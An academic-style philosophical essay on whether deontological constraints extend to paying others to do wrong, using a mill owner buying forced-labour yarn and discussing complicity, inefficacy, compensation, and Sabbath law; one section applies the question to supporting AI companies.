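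Hammerton also considers a repaired rule that ranks a killing as worse than any killings it would prevent. To test it, he imagines that you and Ethel share a car and both want Joe dead. Whichever of you finds the keys tomorrow will drive over and kill him, and tonight you must choose where to leave them. Neither killing would prevent the other in the relevant sense, so the repaired rule doesn't settle where to leave them. Hammerton thinks a deontologist must say you should leave the keys where Ethel will find them, because your first duty is to make sure you don't kill anyone.

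Hammerton's reasoning gives a surprisingly good argument for outsourcing. Suppose the mill owner expects that she will give in and lock her own doors in the next bad year, and that the other mill will use forced labour if she doesn't. On this reasoning, she should sell her spinning room now, while she still has the will, and she will then need yarn from somewhere. But Hammerton's case involves leaving the keys for Ethel, not paying her, and the verdict holds only if all else is equal. An agent-relative rule against forcing people to work doesn't settle whether the owner may pay someone else who does, so she needs another rule for that.

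The agent-neutral reading leaves her less free to buy. Dougherty's own rule covers only killings meant to prevent other killings, but someone with a shared moral vision would presumably also oppose a mill that locks its doors for profit. If she ought to stop the mill when she can, she can hardly be free to pay it. If she takes the rule to mean that there should be as little forced labour as possible, she may buy only when her purchase does not add to it.

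The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell approaches the same disagreement by asking what people should hope for. A "quiet" deontologist obeys constraints but hopes for the best outcome, even if someone else does wrong to bring it about, while a "robust" deontologist wants everyone to obey them. In his essay *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, a trolley will kill five people unless a robot pushes a man in front of it, and the robot follows the onlookers' majority vote. One onlooker is a utilitarian, and the others are quiet deontologists who want the robot to push the man. Voting for this might make them complicit, so Chappell thinks they should abstain and let the utilitarian decide.

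Chappell finds the quiet view odd. Philosophy News' *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, taken from another of his posts, pictures a quiet deontologist by the footbridge shouting "Push! Push! Push!" at someone who has a duty not to. But he thinks the robust view fails. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), he imagines five people who are each about to murder someone, and a man who could prevent all five murders by killing a sixth victim. A robust deontologist prefers the five murders. Now suppose the man kills the sixth victim but fails to prevent the murders, so six people die. This is worse than a successful killing, because five more people are dead. Anyone who ranks the five murders above the successful killing must therefore see a bigger difference between five deaths and six than between one death and six. A deontologist could accept this, since constraints are supposed to hold even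 when breaking them would save more people, but it is a strange belief for a bystander.

On the robust view, the owner should not even want the other mill to force people to work, so she can hardly pay it to do so. On the quiet view, she may be glad of the result if it is good enough overall, perhaps because cheap yarn keeps a decent employer in business, but she still might not be allowed to pay the mill. Chappell accepts that quiet deontologists may have a constraint against assisting in wrongdoing, and ordering yarn looks more like voting to push than abstaining. The quiet view best suits someone who does nothing to encourage the wrong but later benefits from it.

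### Acting on someone else's behalf

The best-known case of one person killing in another's place comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim, a traveller in South America, comes across an army captain who is about to execute twenty innocent Indians. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one, and all twenty beg Jim to accept.

In her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*, Frances Kamm holds that it matters that the idea came from the Captain. She compares two versions in which the prisoners have no chance to consent. In Offer, the Captain proposes the deal. In Scan, Jim watches from a distance with an infallible brain scanner, learns that the Captain would free nineteen if somebody killed one, and shoots without being asked. Kamm holds that in Offer all the blame and liability for the death passes to the Captain, who initiated the "lethal plot", but in Scan some stays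 with Jim. She thinks this makes the shooting "more permissible" in Offer.

McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, rejects both claims. He describes cases between Kamm's two, where Jim and the Captain both help to start things. In one, Jim has done the scan and is muttering to himself about whether to shoot when the Captain overhears him and decides to make the offer. In another, the Captain makes no offer but says in Jim's hearing that he would release the others if only someone would shoot one. McMahan doubts that any criterion could assign the blame in all such cases without seeming arbitrary.

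McMahan also changes Scan so that Jim is a foreign spy who cannot show himself. He thinks Jim must then shoot, and sees no grounds for blaming him or making him compensate the victim's family. The Captain bears all the responsibility, as he does in Offer, so the offer itself makes no difference.

In another version, Jim has only a cheap scanner. It shows that the Captain will free nineteen if someone kills one now, that he would probably make an offer if Jim walked over, and that the Captain is growing irritable and may soon demand two deaths instead of one. On Kamm's view, Jim has some reason to walk over and hope for an offer, because an offer would relieve Jim of responsibility, even though he might end up having to kill two people. McMahan finds it hard to believe that Jim has any reason to take that risk, or that the Captain could decide who gets the blame just by choosing whether to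 speak first.

McMahan then argues that the offer cannot affect whether Jim may shoot, because Jim would do the same thing for the same reason without it. Who will be responsible afterwards gives Jim no further reason to shoot or not to shoot. He suspects bad faith in many people who think otherwise. His examples include subjects in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who overcame their reluctance to hurt someone when they heard the experimenters would be responsible.

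Kamm's other example, which is closer to business, is a landlord who has his lawyer evict a poor tenant. The eviction is wrong but within the landlord's rights. Kamm says that the lawyer may act permissibly and that only the landlord is responsible for the harm. McMahan answers that the landlord's "right to do wrong" is only a right that nobody stop him. It gives him no moral permission to evict the tenant, so he has none to pass on to the lawyer. If the lawyer escapes blame, it is because his professional role excuses him for doing something wrong. He could also resign and return the fee.

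Jim and the lawyer both do the deed themselves, whereas the mill owner is in the position of the Captain or the landlord. If Kamm is right, an owner who commissions forced labour may bear all the responsibility for it, because she started the plot. If McMahan is right, the supplier keeps more of the responsibility, but the owner does not necessarily have less, just as McMahan remarks that the Captain would not necessarily have less if he shared responsibility with Jim. So on either view, people cannot count on reducing their responsibility by getting someone else to act.

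Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that sharing responsibility with someone else need not reduce one's own. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that if he tells Omar this, there is an 80% chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Stringer tells Omar, who freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with the same chance of killing him. In both cases Stringer does something within his direct control, intending and foreseeing that it will cause Mouzone's death, and it does. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases, even though Omar is also fully to blame in the first.

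Other philosophers whom Blomberg discusses think that one person is responsible for another's act only if she authorized or directed it. An owner who commissions forced labour meets this condition. An owner who buys yarn off the shelf has authorized nothing and may not want anyone to be forced, so she meets neither this condition nor Blomberg's conditions for full blame. But Blomberg thinks someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong can bear lesser blame. How much the buyer bears would then depend partly on whether complicity requires making a difference to the wrong or only taking part in it.

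Kamm's test also seems to favour the owner who buys off the shelf, because the supplier started using forced labour without being asked. But any market has counterparts to McMahan's in-between cases. Suppose the owner announces at the yarn market that she will buy any amount at 3, knowing that nobody can spin it for less than 6 with paid labour. She has not asked anyone to lock up spinners, but her announcement is like the Captain's hint, which McMahan compares to the king asking, in front of several knights, whether no one would rid him of Thomas Becket.

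### What the refusal is for

Whether the ban should extend to paying depends on why the owner refuses. She may refuse because the spinners have a right not to be used. Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* sets out a Kantian version of this idea. One person treats another as a means if she behaves towards him in pursuit of a goal and intends his presence or participation to help her reach it. She treats him as a *mere* means if he also has not given free and informed consent and could reasonably refuse it. On this view, people have dignity, which nobody may trade for anything else, however valuable.

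An owner who commissions yarn from the locked mill intends the spinners to take part, and they have not consented. She uses them just as the mill does, which defeats the point of her refusal. If she instead buys a single bale that was spun before she arrived, she can say that she had no plans for the spinners and did nothing to them. A regular customer can't say this so easily, because she needs somebody to go on spinning. Even the buyer of a single bale saves money because somebody else ignored the spinners' rights. Her refusal still has a point, since she has used nobody herself, but the spinners have gained nothing from it.

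She may instead refuse for the sake of her own integrity, because she doesn't want to be a person who forces others to work. If this means only that she must never turn the key herself, she can buy as much yarn as she likes. But the complaint about clean hands was aimed at this attitude, and Dougherty finds it hard to believe that a wish to avoid dirtying one's hands could be an important moral reason, let alone one that justifies letting more people die. Integrity usually means something broader, that a person's life fits her beliefs. An owner who orders forced labour every month has made it part of her business, which defeats the point of refusing. Buying an occasional bale from a wholesaler is easier to reconcile with her beliefs, though perhaps not if she would be ashamed for her own weavers to find out where it came from.

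If a constraint is meant to make her trustworthy, whether it also bans paying for the act depends on who has to trust her and with what. A neighbour who knows that she never steals can leave his loom in an open shed. But if she would buy the loom from a thief, the constraint completely fails in its purpose and he has to lock the shed, because he cares about losing the loom, not about who takes it. Her cloth customers may only want to know that she won't cheat them, and they can still trust her on that if she buys yarn from the locked mill, though some might wonder what else she would pay for. Ao and Wu's cooperative AI would reassure nobody if its user could hire a cheat to take its place.

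A wider rule is also harder for outsiders to check. A visitor can see whether the owner locks her doors, but to find out whether her suppliers lock theirs, he would have to trace her yarn through every merchant who handled it. An owner who wants the trust that comes with the wider rule may therefore have to buy from a few suppliers that anyone can inspect, and pay more for her yarn.

Finally, she may keep to constraints because the world goes better when people do. Chappell (2023), in *Deontic Fictionalism*, explains that consequentialists can value constraints as practical norms in this way without changing their moral theory. *What Deontological Bars?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the idea to assassinating bad leaders. People who expect an assassination to do good are often wrong. Even when one of them is right, far more people believe they can make such forecasts than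 really can, so it is better if none of them act on their forecasts. Both reasons count equally against hiring an assassin, so a ban on assassination that rests on them must also ban paying for it.

The essay has more difficulty with wrongs that are already common. It tentatively settles on a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that you would be cooperating while your enemy does not. Ukraine may therefore keep its army, even though a world without armies would be better. The mill owner, who is losing to rivals that use forced labour, could claim the same exception, but only if she were losing badly. The essay's author thinks that losing 10% of his subscribers to less truthful bloggers would not justify spreading misinformation, and does not know what percentage would.

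The exception could also justify too much. If it allows her to buy the yarn, it might allow her to lock her own doors. The author notes that it would even justify taking a job as a concentration camp guard to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. He raises that example while discussing whether people may give money or support to the least irresponsible of several AI companies, any of which might cause a catastrophe. He concludes, without much confidence, that people may do so.

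An owner who cares about outcomes therefore defeats her purpose if her purchases lead to more forced labour or weaken a norm that limited it. Buying yarn that the supplier would have spun anyway might have neither effect. But if every mill owner in the region bought on that assumption, the supplier would need many more spinners.

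## Whether buying makes the buyer complicit

An owner who buys yarn off the shelf has not forced anyone to work or asked anyone else to do so. If she shares responsibility for the forced labour, it must be because she paid for what it produced. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set out general conditions for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), and Katz (2023) applies them to shopping in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*. The act must be voluntary and not accidental, and it must contribute causally to someone else's wrong. The person must also have believed, or had good reason to believe, that the other was doing wrong or planning to, and that her act would contribute to it.

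Someone who meets these conditions, even barely, is answerable for what she did, but she may still have been right to do it. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, discusses Lepora and Goodin's example of Oskar Schindler, who made armaments for the Nazi regime but also employed more than 1,200 Jewish workers whom the regime would otherwise have deported to concentration camps.

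Katz compares two shoppers. Aisha admires embroidered dresses at a mall stall. Bob, the stallholder, tells her they come from his factory abroad, where he owns slaves, many of them children. Carla finds similar dresses in Big Box, a national chain, and learns from a campaign website that Big Box buys them from factories that use child slaves. Both women know enough to be complicit, and neither is forced to buy.

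Aisha's dress already exists, so her money cannot contribute to making it. But her money helps Bob stay in business, and he has so few customers that he may notice a lost sale and plan for fewer dresses. Similarly, if the mill owner buys yarn that was spun before she arrived, her payment can contribute only to later forced labour.

Lawford-Smith argues in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* that a buyer can also be at fault over work that is already finished. If a friend tells you about a racist remark he made and you let it pass, you overlook that wrong and show him that you would overlook another. A buyer who knows a shirt was made unjustly and has no good enough reason to buy it does much the same. Poverty might be one, but the convenience of a nearby shop would not.

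Carla's purchase is harder to connect with slavery. Big Box expects sales to rise and fall, and it plans to mark down or throw away whatever it cannot sell. If Carla leaves the dress on the rack, the managers will see nothing unusual and will probably order as many as before.

### Whether one purchase changes anything

In *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*, Budolfson describes a coffee shop whose managers stay home on Thanksgiving and threaten to cut their employees' hours unless they work that day for no extra pay. One customer's breakfast will not affect whether the shop opens next year. If she stays away, she misses breakfast and the staff gain nothing, but they are better off if she goes and leaves a large tip. Budolfson concludes that she may go, though he allows that some acts are wrong in themselves even when they make no difference.

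The usual reply is that a small chance of doing great harm can matter as much as the certainty of doing a little. Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who sells factory-farmed chickens and orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 change nothing and one causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. The customers can't tell which of them it will be, so each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, an average of one chicken each. If the crate held 1,000 birds, the chance would be 1 in 1,000 and the harm 1,000 birds, so the average would still be one.

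Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this reply fails. One of his examples, quoted in *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022), is a man called Richard who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. The chance that one more customer will push sales past 18,000 is far below 1 in 5,000, so buying a shirt adds, on average, much less than one shirt to his output. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar slack. Many ranchers, for instance, raise about as many cattle as they can afford to, and feed them less when prices are unfavorable.

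Isaacs and colleagues answer by reasoning from the combined effect of many purchases. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The increase is smaller than a million because the extra demand raises the price, which leads other people to buy fewer. If a million purchases together have this effect, they can't all add almost nothing. A shopper who knows a store's sales and ordering policy might have good reason to think her own purchase adds almost nothing. Most shoppers don't know this, so they should expect each chicken they buy to have an effect somewhere near the average of 0.76 chickens.

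*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) raises a further difficulty for Budolfson by asking how many people would have to change their habits to use up the slack. It argues that the best reasons for thinking one person needn't bother apply equally to a whole group. If so, those reasons cannot explain how each buyer could be blameless when the buyers together do harm.

Isaacs and colleagues seem to have the stronger case when buyers lack inside information. Richard's customers are safe only because they know how he runs his business. The 0.76 figure is an estimate for chickens, but it gives some idea of the stakes for a mill owner who minds the harm itself. In the earlier model, she saves 3 on each bolt by buying yarn at 3, and would pay 4 to prevent a bolt's worth of forced spinning. If each purchase adds 0.76 of a bolt's worth, she would pay 3.04 to prevent that harm, slightly more than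 she saves.

### Contributing without making a difference

Katz thinks Carla is complicit even if her purchase makes no difference. Suppose a measure needs three votes to pass, and A, B, C and D all vote for it. The measure would have passed without A. But A belongs to three groups of three voters, such as A, B and C, that were each just large enough to pass it and would have fallen short without A. For this reason, Katz counts A's vote as one of the causes of the measure passing, along with the votes of B, C and D.

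In one version of the Big Box case, the chain would stop stocking the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people a year bought them. A million people a year buy them, and Carla is one more. Big Box would keep stocking the dresses without her purchase, but she is still one of the buyers who keep sales above 10,000.

This test may count too many acts as causes. The votes of A, B and C, together with a passer-by kicking a rock, would also have been enough to pass the measure. Katz replies that we should consider only acts of a kind that normally affect the outcome. He insists only that the test matches our judgments, not that it is the right theory of causation. If ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man and ten rocks would have killed him, every thrower can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but Katz is reluctant to excuse them all.

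So Aisha can't avoid complicity by leaving Bob's stall and buying her slave-made dress at Big Box. Someone who takes a discarded dress from the dumpster behind the store is in a different position, because nobody at Big Box gets money from it.

But Carla's complicity may be so small that it hardly matters. Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the wrong by the size of the contribution. Slavery is terrible, so even a tiny contribution to it has some moral weight. But lighting a gas oven also creates a tiny risk of killing someone, and we do not usually think cooking is wrong.

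How wrong the purchase is then depends on Carla's reasons for it. If a fair-trade shop sells an equally nice dress at the same price, Katz thinks she should buy that one. If the fair-trade dress costs three times as much, and she is a mother on a tight budget who needs a dress for her daughter's first day at school, he thinks buying from Big Box may not be wrong. He is less sure if Carla could afford the fair-trade dress but would rather spend the money on herself.

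Katz adds reasons against buying that don't depend on the size of the contribution. Carla may compromise her integrity, grow indifferent to wrongdoing, or show disregard for the slaves. He regards such disregard as closer to an offence than to a clear wrong, and if Carla campaigns against sweatshops, she shows plenty of regard in other ways. He concludes that buying is often not wrong overall, for example if Carla gives what she saves to a charity that prevents more suffering than she contributes to, though it would be even better to give the money and not buy the dress.

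### Taking part in a wrong

Other philosophers think buyers are complicit because they take part in the wrong, whether or not they help to cause it. Christopher Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. No single aircrew made much difference to the destruction, but each flew to do its part in a joint raid. In Kutz's account, people act together when they have roughly the same idea of a shared goal and each does something intended to contribute to it. Each is then accountable for what they all do. Even a crewman who hated the raid, and flew only because he feared a dishonourable discharge, took part in it.

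Adrienne Martin extends this to people who buy factory-farmed meat. She accepts that no single buyer affects the farms, but the buyers together do, since they signal demand. She argues that anyone who buys the meat voluntarily joins the group and shares its complicity. David Schwartz goes further and counts a company's customers as participants in the same enterprise as its staff.

Katz objects that Carla shares no goal with any of these people. She wants a dress. She isn't trying to help Big Box make a profit, and she probably gives no thought to its other customers. People who buy the same product are no more acting together than strangers who happen to take the same train to Chicago.

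Lawford-Smith has a different objection. In her example, Manu knows that his workmates want to play rugby in the park, so he clears some picnickers off the field by shouting at them, kicking their plates and spitting in their salad. As she reads Kutz, the workmates are also accountable for this, because Manu did it to further their game. She finds that hard to believe. On the same reading, a mill owner who had joined a common enterprise with her supplier would be accountable for every beating the supplier's guards gave to keep up production.

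Tristram McPherson's version requires less for complicity. A company with a wrongful plan needs people in various roles, including customer, and anyone who knowingly fills one is complicit. This fits the yarn trade well, since nobody would lock up spinners without expecting to sell what they spin. Katz largely agrees but doubts that we can explain what it means to fill a role without mentioning causes. Big Box already has more customers than it needs, so Carla isn't filling an empty role. Julia Driver, who also starts from Kutz's idea, accepts that buying counts as participation only if it is the kind of act that can contribute to such wrongs, which brings her position close to Katz's.

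Katz's objection to joint action works for shoppers but not for every buyer. An owner who signs a yearly contract with the locked mill agrees on quantities and delivery dates, and both work to fill the order. She need not want the spinners to suffer, just as the reluctant crewman did not want to destroy Dresden.

### When the supplier depends on the buyer

The owner saves too little on a single bale to keep her mill in business. To recover much of her handicap, she must buy most of her yarn from the locked mill, year after year. Suppose the locked mill sells enough yarn for 1,000 bolts a year, earns 1 on the yarn for each bolt, and pays a fixed 700 a year for its building and guards. Its profit is 300. If she buys the yarn for 400 of those bolts and then takes her business elsewhere, the locked mill will lose 100 a year unless it finds another customer. So she is helping to keep the spinners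 locked in, and we can see this without a theory of thresholds or surplus votes.

Lawford-Smith makes an exception to her account for such customers. She holds that ordinary shoppers don't conspire with manufacturers, because no company consults them. But the few people who can afford haute couture may have enough influence over its makers to count as conspiring with them, which is worse than complicity.

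Lepora and Goodin judge how much a person contributes to a wrong by asking how essential her act is to the wrong, how close it is to the wrong, whether she can undo it, whether she repeats it, whether she helps to make the plan, and whether she and the wrongdoer respond to each other. Lawford-Smith applies these criteria to consumers and thinks that even ordinary consumers' contributions may be fairly large, since they buy the same things repeatedly and their purchases are hard to undo. Katz judges their contributions to be much smaller because he looks mainly at how little each purchase adds.

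The owner would count as highly complicit on either approach. The locked mill depends on her orders and plans around them, and if she sends it a forecast of next year's needs, she is helping to plan the forced labour. Lepora and Goodin treat disapproval as the least we should expect of anyone, so if she sincerely disapproves of the forced labour, she is less blameworthy than somebody who approves of it, but still blameworthy.

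The mill owner has a stronger excuse than most shoppers, because her weavers may lose their jobs if her mill closes. But she saves enough to rescue her business only because she buys a great deal of yarn, which also makes her contribution larger. The mother on a tight budget in Katz's example saves only a little, but she contributes almost nothing.

A firm can sometimes buy everything it needs from wrongdoers and still be a small customer. If the yarn comes from a market that supplies ten thousand similar mills, the owner could recover most of her handicap while buying only a ten-thousandth of what is sold. Budolfson's argument about slack might then apply to her as well as to Carla. The argument from expected effects would still count against her, because it depends on how much she buys, not on her share of the market. If buying yarn for one bolt adds 0.76 of a bolt's worth of forced spinning,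 buying yarn for 400 bolts adds about 304 bolts' worth, however many other customers there are.

### Who decides how the yarn is made

*Against Market Complicity* argues that trading with people doesn't make us responsible for what they do. If shoppers who buy sweatshop goods were guilty of abusing the workers, the essay argues, employers would be guilty when employees used their health insurance to end a pregnancy. It holds that we are not responsible for decisions we have no power to make. It concludes that sellers should not turn away customers whose religion or morals they dislike, and that employers should leave employees' personal moral choices alone.

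This view deserves more sympathy than writers on complicity usually give it. Markets let people who disagree deeply about right and wrong do business without inspecting each other's lives. Budolfson makes a related point about breakfast cereal, which companies make and deliver using wrongfully produced fuels and materials. If any connection with wrongdoing made a purchase wrong, we could buy almost nothing.

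But an employer pays for work, and what the employee later does with her wages or insurance is not part of how she did that work. The mill owner pays for yarn that is so cheap because the supplier forces people to spin it. The case against complicity is more persuasive when the owner buys something harmless from the same supplier, such as dye made by paid workers. Even then, Katz might disagree. He thinks an agency that gives a government money for the arts is complicit in ethnic cleansing that the government is carrying out elsewhere, perhaps because the gift makes the government look more legitimate.

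*A Critical Realist Model of Markets* suggests separating the moral question from the causal one. Economics can't determine whether consumers are morally responsible for injustices abroad, but it should be able to determine whether there is any causal connection between consumers and those injustices. Someone who denies that consumers are responsible doesn't have to dispute the connection, since the denial is a claim about who had the power to decide.

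That makes it a poor defence for a large buyer. A customer who takes 40% of the locked mill's yarn has some power over how the mill makes it. She could use that power to end the wrong by refusing to renew her order until the doors are open. But yarn costs 6 to spin with paid labour, so the mill would then have to charge at least 6. She could spin her own for that, so she would no longer gain by buying from the mill.

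### Supporting the less dangerous AI company

People who fear that AI could destroy humanity disagree about a similar case. Some want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race to build superintelligence, while others want governments to pause or ban the research. *What Deontological Bars?* gives an example in which the risk of catastrophe is 90% with one company's product and 80% with a competitor's. Some supporters of a pause suspect that giving the competitor money or encouragement breaks a moral rule, even if it reduces the danger.

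Supporting the safer company may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the two companies are equally likely to win, and the overall risk is 85%. If support raises the safer company's chance of winning to 60%, the overall risk falls to 84%. But if the extra money also makes both companies rush, adding two percentage points to the risk from each, the overall risk rises to 86%. Someone who cares only about outcomes would need to know which effect is larger.

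Supporters also differ from one another under Lepora and Goodin's conditions. A person who pays for a monthly subscription is in much the same position as Carla. An investor who provides billions, or an engineer whom the company would struggle to replace, is more like the mill owner. The investor and the engineer also share more of the company's purpose than Carla shares of Big Box's, because they want it to be the first to build the dangerous product.

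The essay's author tentatively holds that people may support AI companies. He argues that any norm against doing so has already broken down, since the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and he sees no group holding back whom a new supporter would let down. The same argument would permit taking the camp guard's job. He thinks you would have to act as if everyone else would follow your rule, knowing that they won't, to turn that job down, and a threatened country that reasoned this way would disarm.

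His argument about norms shows at most that supporters don't betray anyone who is holding back. They may still contribute to the danger. If building the product is wrong, an investor who puts in billions helps to do something wrong, whether or not others have already invested.

### Workers who gain from the trade

Some defenders of sweatshops think that buyers do nothing wrong, because the workers are better off with the jobs. *Sweatshops and Consumer Choices* (Ferguson and Ostmann 2018) reports that in 2000 the average income in Nicaragua was about $470 a year, while workers at the garment firm Chentex could earn between $700 and $900. A shopper who refuses to buy the clothes these workers make might harm them more than one who buys the clothes without thinking about it.

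The argument doesn't apply to the locked mill, which would not need locks if its spinners preferred the work to their alternatives. The argument does apply to a mill that pays very little to people who have no better option, and many real tainted goods probably come from places like that.

An employer can wrong even workers who are glad of the job. *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Dangers of Theoretical Oversimplification* argues that it is sometimes right to let others do wrong. An employer may be acting wrongly even if outsiders should not stop sweatshop work, though many writers assume otherwise. The employer may be able to pay more, whereas outsiders may only be able to leave the jobs alone or destroy them. Brock also holds that a bargain can be voluntary, good for both sides and still exploitative. A buyer has fewer options than the employer but more than a bystander, because she can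 also pay the workers herself.

Ferguson and Ostmann recommend that a shopper buy the sweatshop product and send the worker the missing part of a fair wage. Their shopper, Alice, can buy an American T-shirt for $20 or an identical one from a Bangladeshi sweatshop for $5. Suppose a Bangladeshi worker is paid $3 a day to make 100 shirts, and a fair wage would be $30. The worker is then underpaid by $27 a day, or 27 cents a shirt, so Alice can buy the $5 shirt and send the worker 27 cents, perhaps by mobile phone. Ferguson and Ostmann argue that this is better than just buying either shirt, because it supports jobs where people need them most and makes up the shortfall in the wage.

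Alice doesn't have to find the person who sewed her shirt. If a thief takes $5 from Carol and $5 from Dennis and gives Alice one of the bills, she can settle her debt by returning $5 to either of them. Similarly, she can pay any of the workers the factory underpaid, as long as nobody has already compensated that worker.

The factory may cut wages once it learns that customers are topping them up. Ferguson and Ostmann expect that a factory would take only part of the money, because customers would stop paying if none of it reached the workers. The factory would hardly notice 27 cents from Alice, but it would certainly notice payments from a customer who buys 40% of its output. The problem is therefore worse for the kind of buyer who gains most from outsourcing. Workers who are free to leave have some protection against a wage cut, but locked-in spinners have none, and their guards could take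 the money.

Compensation also can't undo the violation of a right. It is wrong for Bob to punch Alice even if he then pays her enough to leave her no worse off, and Ferguson and Ostmann accept that something similar is true of workers' rights. They still think Alice does best by paying, since the factory has already wronged the workers by the time she walks into the shop. A regular customer can't fully rely on this defence, because she is also paying for shirts that nobody has sewn yet.

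### Giving back the gain

A buyer might owe the victims something even if she had no part in the wrong. Suppose the mill owner has bought yarn for years from a merchant she had good reason to trust, and then learns that it came from the locked mill. She wasn't complicit, because she neither knew nor should have known, but she has profited from forced labour.

Daniel Butt, like several other philosophers, thinks that innocent people can owe something to the victims of a wrong simply because they benefited from it. Barry and Wiens (2014) adapt one of his examples in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. You have saved $2,000 to repave your driveway, and your neighbour has paid a contractor $2,000 to repave his. An enemy of his switches the house numbers, so the contractor paves yours instead. You read in a note that the work is a gift from a friend, and you spend your savings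 on a holiday. When the truth comes out, the enemy has vanished. Butt suggests that you pay your neighbour what you would have been willing to pay for the driveway.

Barry and Wiens deny that benefiting from a wrong is enough by itself to give someone a special duty to the victim. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, she must return it. But if two people meet in a café while sheltering from a terrorist's bomb and later grow rich in business together, they have no special duty to the injured. Barry and Wiens think the difference depends on whether keeping the benefit prolongs the victim's loss. John is still without his car as long as Susan has it. If Bill sells the car, gives Susan the money and later compensates John in full, she no longer owes John anything.

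On this view, the owner who trusted her merchant probably owes the spinners something, because the locked mill withheld their wages, part of that money reached her as cheap yarn, and nobody has paid them. She may owe less if she has already spent her savings in good faith. But if robbers burn down a rival's warehouse and she sells more cloth as a result, she can keep the profit, since she holds nothing that belongs to the rival. A constrained agent can therefore gain from some wrongs without being complicit or owing the victims anything, but only if she did nothing to encourage those wrongs.

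Barry and Wiens set aside people who knowingly receive stolen goods, who surely owe at least as much as innocent recipients. Ferguson and Ostmann argue that a factory can't give its customers a valid claim to money it had no right to keep. Lawford-Smith cites Avia Pasternak's stricter proposal that people who knowingly seek benefits from wrongdoing, or could avoid them without undue hardship, may owe the victims more than they gained.

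All of these debts reduce the owner's gain from outsourcing. She earned 4 a bolt when she spun her own yarn, while her rival earned 8. Buying yarn at 3 raises her earnings to 7. If she gives the spinners the 3 she has saved, she earns 4 again and is as far behind her rival as before. If the whole difference in cost between forced and paid spinning is wages the spinners should have received, the mill has deprived them of 4 a bolt. If she paid all of that herself, she would earn 3, less than she did before she began buying, because the supplier keeps its profit of 1.

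Alice does much better, keeping $14.73 of the $15 she saves on the shirt after paying back 27 cents. Most of her saving did not come from unfair wages, since paying fair wages in Bangladesh adds very little to the cost of a shirt. But a Bangladeshi factory that paid fair wages could presumably sell her the same shirt for about $5.27, and she would then have nothing to pay back. A buyer who compensates the workers in full can keep only the part of the saving that a fair-paying supplier in the same place could also have offered her. Where no such supplier exists, buying the tainted good and compensating the workers may be her only way to get that saving.

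## How religions and courts have ruled on outsourced wrongs

Rabbis, monks, theologians and judges have had to decide whether a ban on doing something also covers benefiting from it. The question usually came up because someone had found a way to benefit without doing the act.

### Work that others do on the Sabbath

Jewish law forbids Jews to do certain kinds of work on the Sabbath, such as lighting a fire. These laws do not bind non-Jews, so a Jew could ask a non-Jewish neighbour to light a lamp. The rabbis therefore forbade the request too. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, explained that people who could ask others to do the work would begin to take the Sabbath lightly and might end up doing it themselves.

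A non-Jewish neighbour does nothing wrong by lighting a lamp on the Sabbath, so a Jew who asks him to is not complicit in a wrong. The rabbis extended the ban on Sabbath work to such requests to protect the Sabbath. Their rulings show how a rule about one's own conduct can grow to cover other people's acts, but they do not establish what the mill owner owes the spinners.

Posen Library's *Mishnah Shabbat* gives the rule for when a non-Jew lights a lamp on the Sabbath without being asked. It comes from the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE. A Jew may use the light if the non-Jew lit the lamp for himself, but not if he lit it for the Jew. The same rule applies to water that a non-Jew draws for animals and to a plank that he puts down to get off a ship. Rabban Gamaliel, a leading rabbi, once walked off a ship on such a plank with a group of elders.

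In a Talmud story translated on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, a non-Jew came in and lit a lamp, and the sage Shmuel turned his face away from it. When Shmuel saw the man take out a document and read it, he concluded that the man had lit the lamp for himself, and he turned back. *Babylonian Talmud Shabbat 122b* (Schwartz, 2009) explains that Shmuel would not benefit from the light as long as he thought it was for the Jews in the room.

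The rabbis also asked whether using the product of someone's work might lead him to do more of it. OU Torah's *When a Non-Jew Performs Labor for Himself* summarizes Maimonides' rule about grass that a non-Jew gathers for his own animal. A Jew may let his animal eat some of it if the two men are strangers, but not if they know each other, because the non-Jew might gather more for him. This concern doesn't apply to a lamp because, as the Talmud puts it, a lamp for one is a lamp for a hundred. Yarn is more like grass, because a mill with a second customer has to spin more of it.

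Work that a non-Jew is paid to do still counts as done for the Jew who pays him. *The Laws Pertaining to a Light Kindled by a Non-Jew on Shabbos*, a chapter of a later code, deals with a Jew who pays a non-Jew a set fee for each lamp but never tells him to light any on the Sabbath. If he does light one on the Sabbath, no Jew may use it, even one who had no part in hiring him. By the same reasoning, the mill owner could not defend a standing order by saying she let the supplier decide how to fill it.

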